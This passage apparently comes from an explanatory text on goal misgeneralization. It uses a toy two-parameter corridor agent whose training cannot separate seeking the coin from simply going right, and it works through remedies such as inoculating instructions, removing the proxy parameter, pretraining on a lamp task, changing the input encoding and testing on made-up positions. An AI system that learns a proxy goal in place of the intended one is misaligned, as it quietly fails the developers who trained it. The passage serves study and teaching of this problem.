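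Developers who know that the likely proxy is going right might consider inoculation. In the two-parameter network, we can represent an instruction to go right as a constant added to $b + w\,c$ during training. If the constant is 3 and training stops when the total reaches 6, the parameters supply only the other 3. With inputs of 1 and −1 and both parameters starting at zero, each rises to 1.5. After training, without the instruction, the agent goes right 95% of the time when the coin is on the right, but goes left or right with equal probability when it is on the left, which is no improvement. The instruction to use Spanish worked because it did not account for the capitals. An instruction to go right accounts for every move a coin-seeker makes in training, so it weakens the push towards both dispositions equally.

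Removing the proxy from the network works. If the designers hold $b$ at zero, training has to raise $w$ to 6, and the agent then goes left 99.8% of the time when the coin is on its left. In a network with millions of parameters, the designers would first have to find whatever corresponds to $b$ and check that removing it doesn't also remove the agent's ability to walk right.

They can also train the network on a different task first. If they have another corridor with a lamp that they can move, they could train the network to go to the lamp, wherever it is, and then train it to reach the coin. The second stage still doesn't favour going to the coin over going right, but it starts from a network that already responds to an object's position. This helps only if the network treats the coin as the same sort of thing as the lamp. A network that picks out the lamp by its brightness may ignore a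 dull coin and learn to go right instead.

The encoding of the coin's direction is easier to change. In the two-parameter network, encoding the direction as 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1 makes nearly every run produce a coin-seeker.

The designers' next step depends on whether they can test the trained network. They may be able to enter made-up positions for the agent and the coin and read off the network's preferred move, even though they can't run such an episode. In that case, they could train ten networks with the better encoding, test each with coins on both sides of the agent in many positions, and keep one that moves towards the coin in all of them. Even with inputs of 1 and −1, the best of ten networks would typically go left about 90% of the time when the coin is on its left, which is enough to reach a coin in cell 2 in almost every episode. The designers could also label made-up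 positions with the correct moves and train on them, which would provide cases that distinguish the intended trait from the proxy, as the real corridor can't. They should keep some positions out of training for the test.

If they can't test the networks at all, they have to rely on their understanding of how the network learns. They fully understand how the two-parameter network learns, so they could use the better encoding with some confidence. For a larger network, they could combine the lamp with a favourable encoding, but they couldn't find out whether it had worked until someone put a coin somewhere else.
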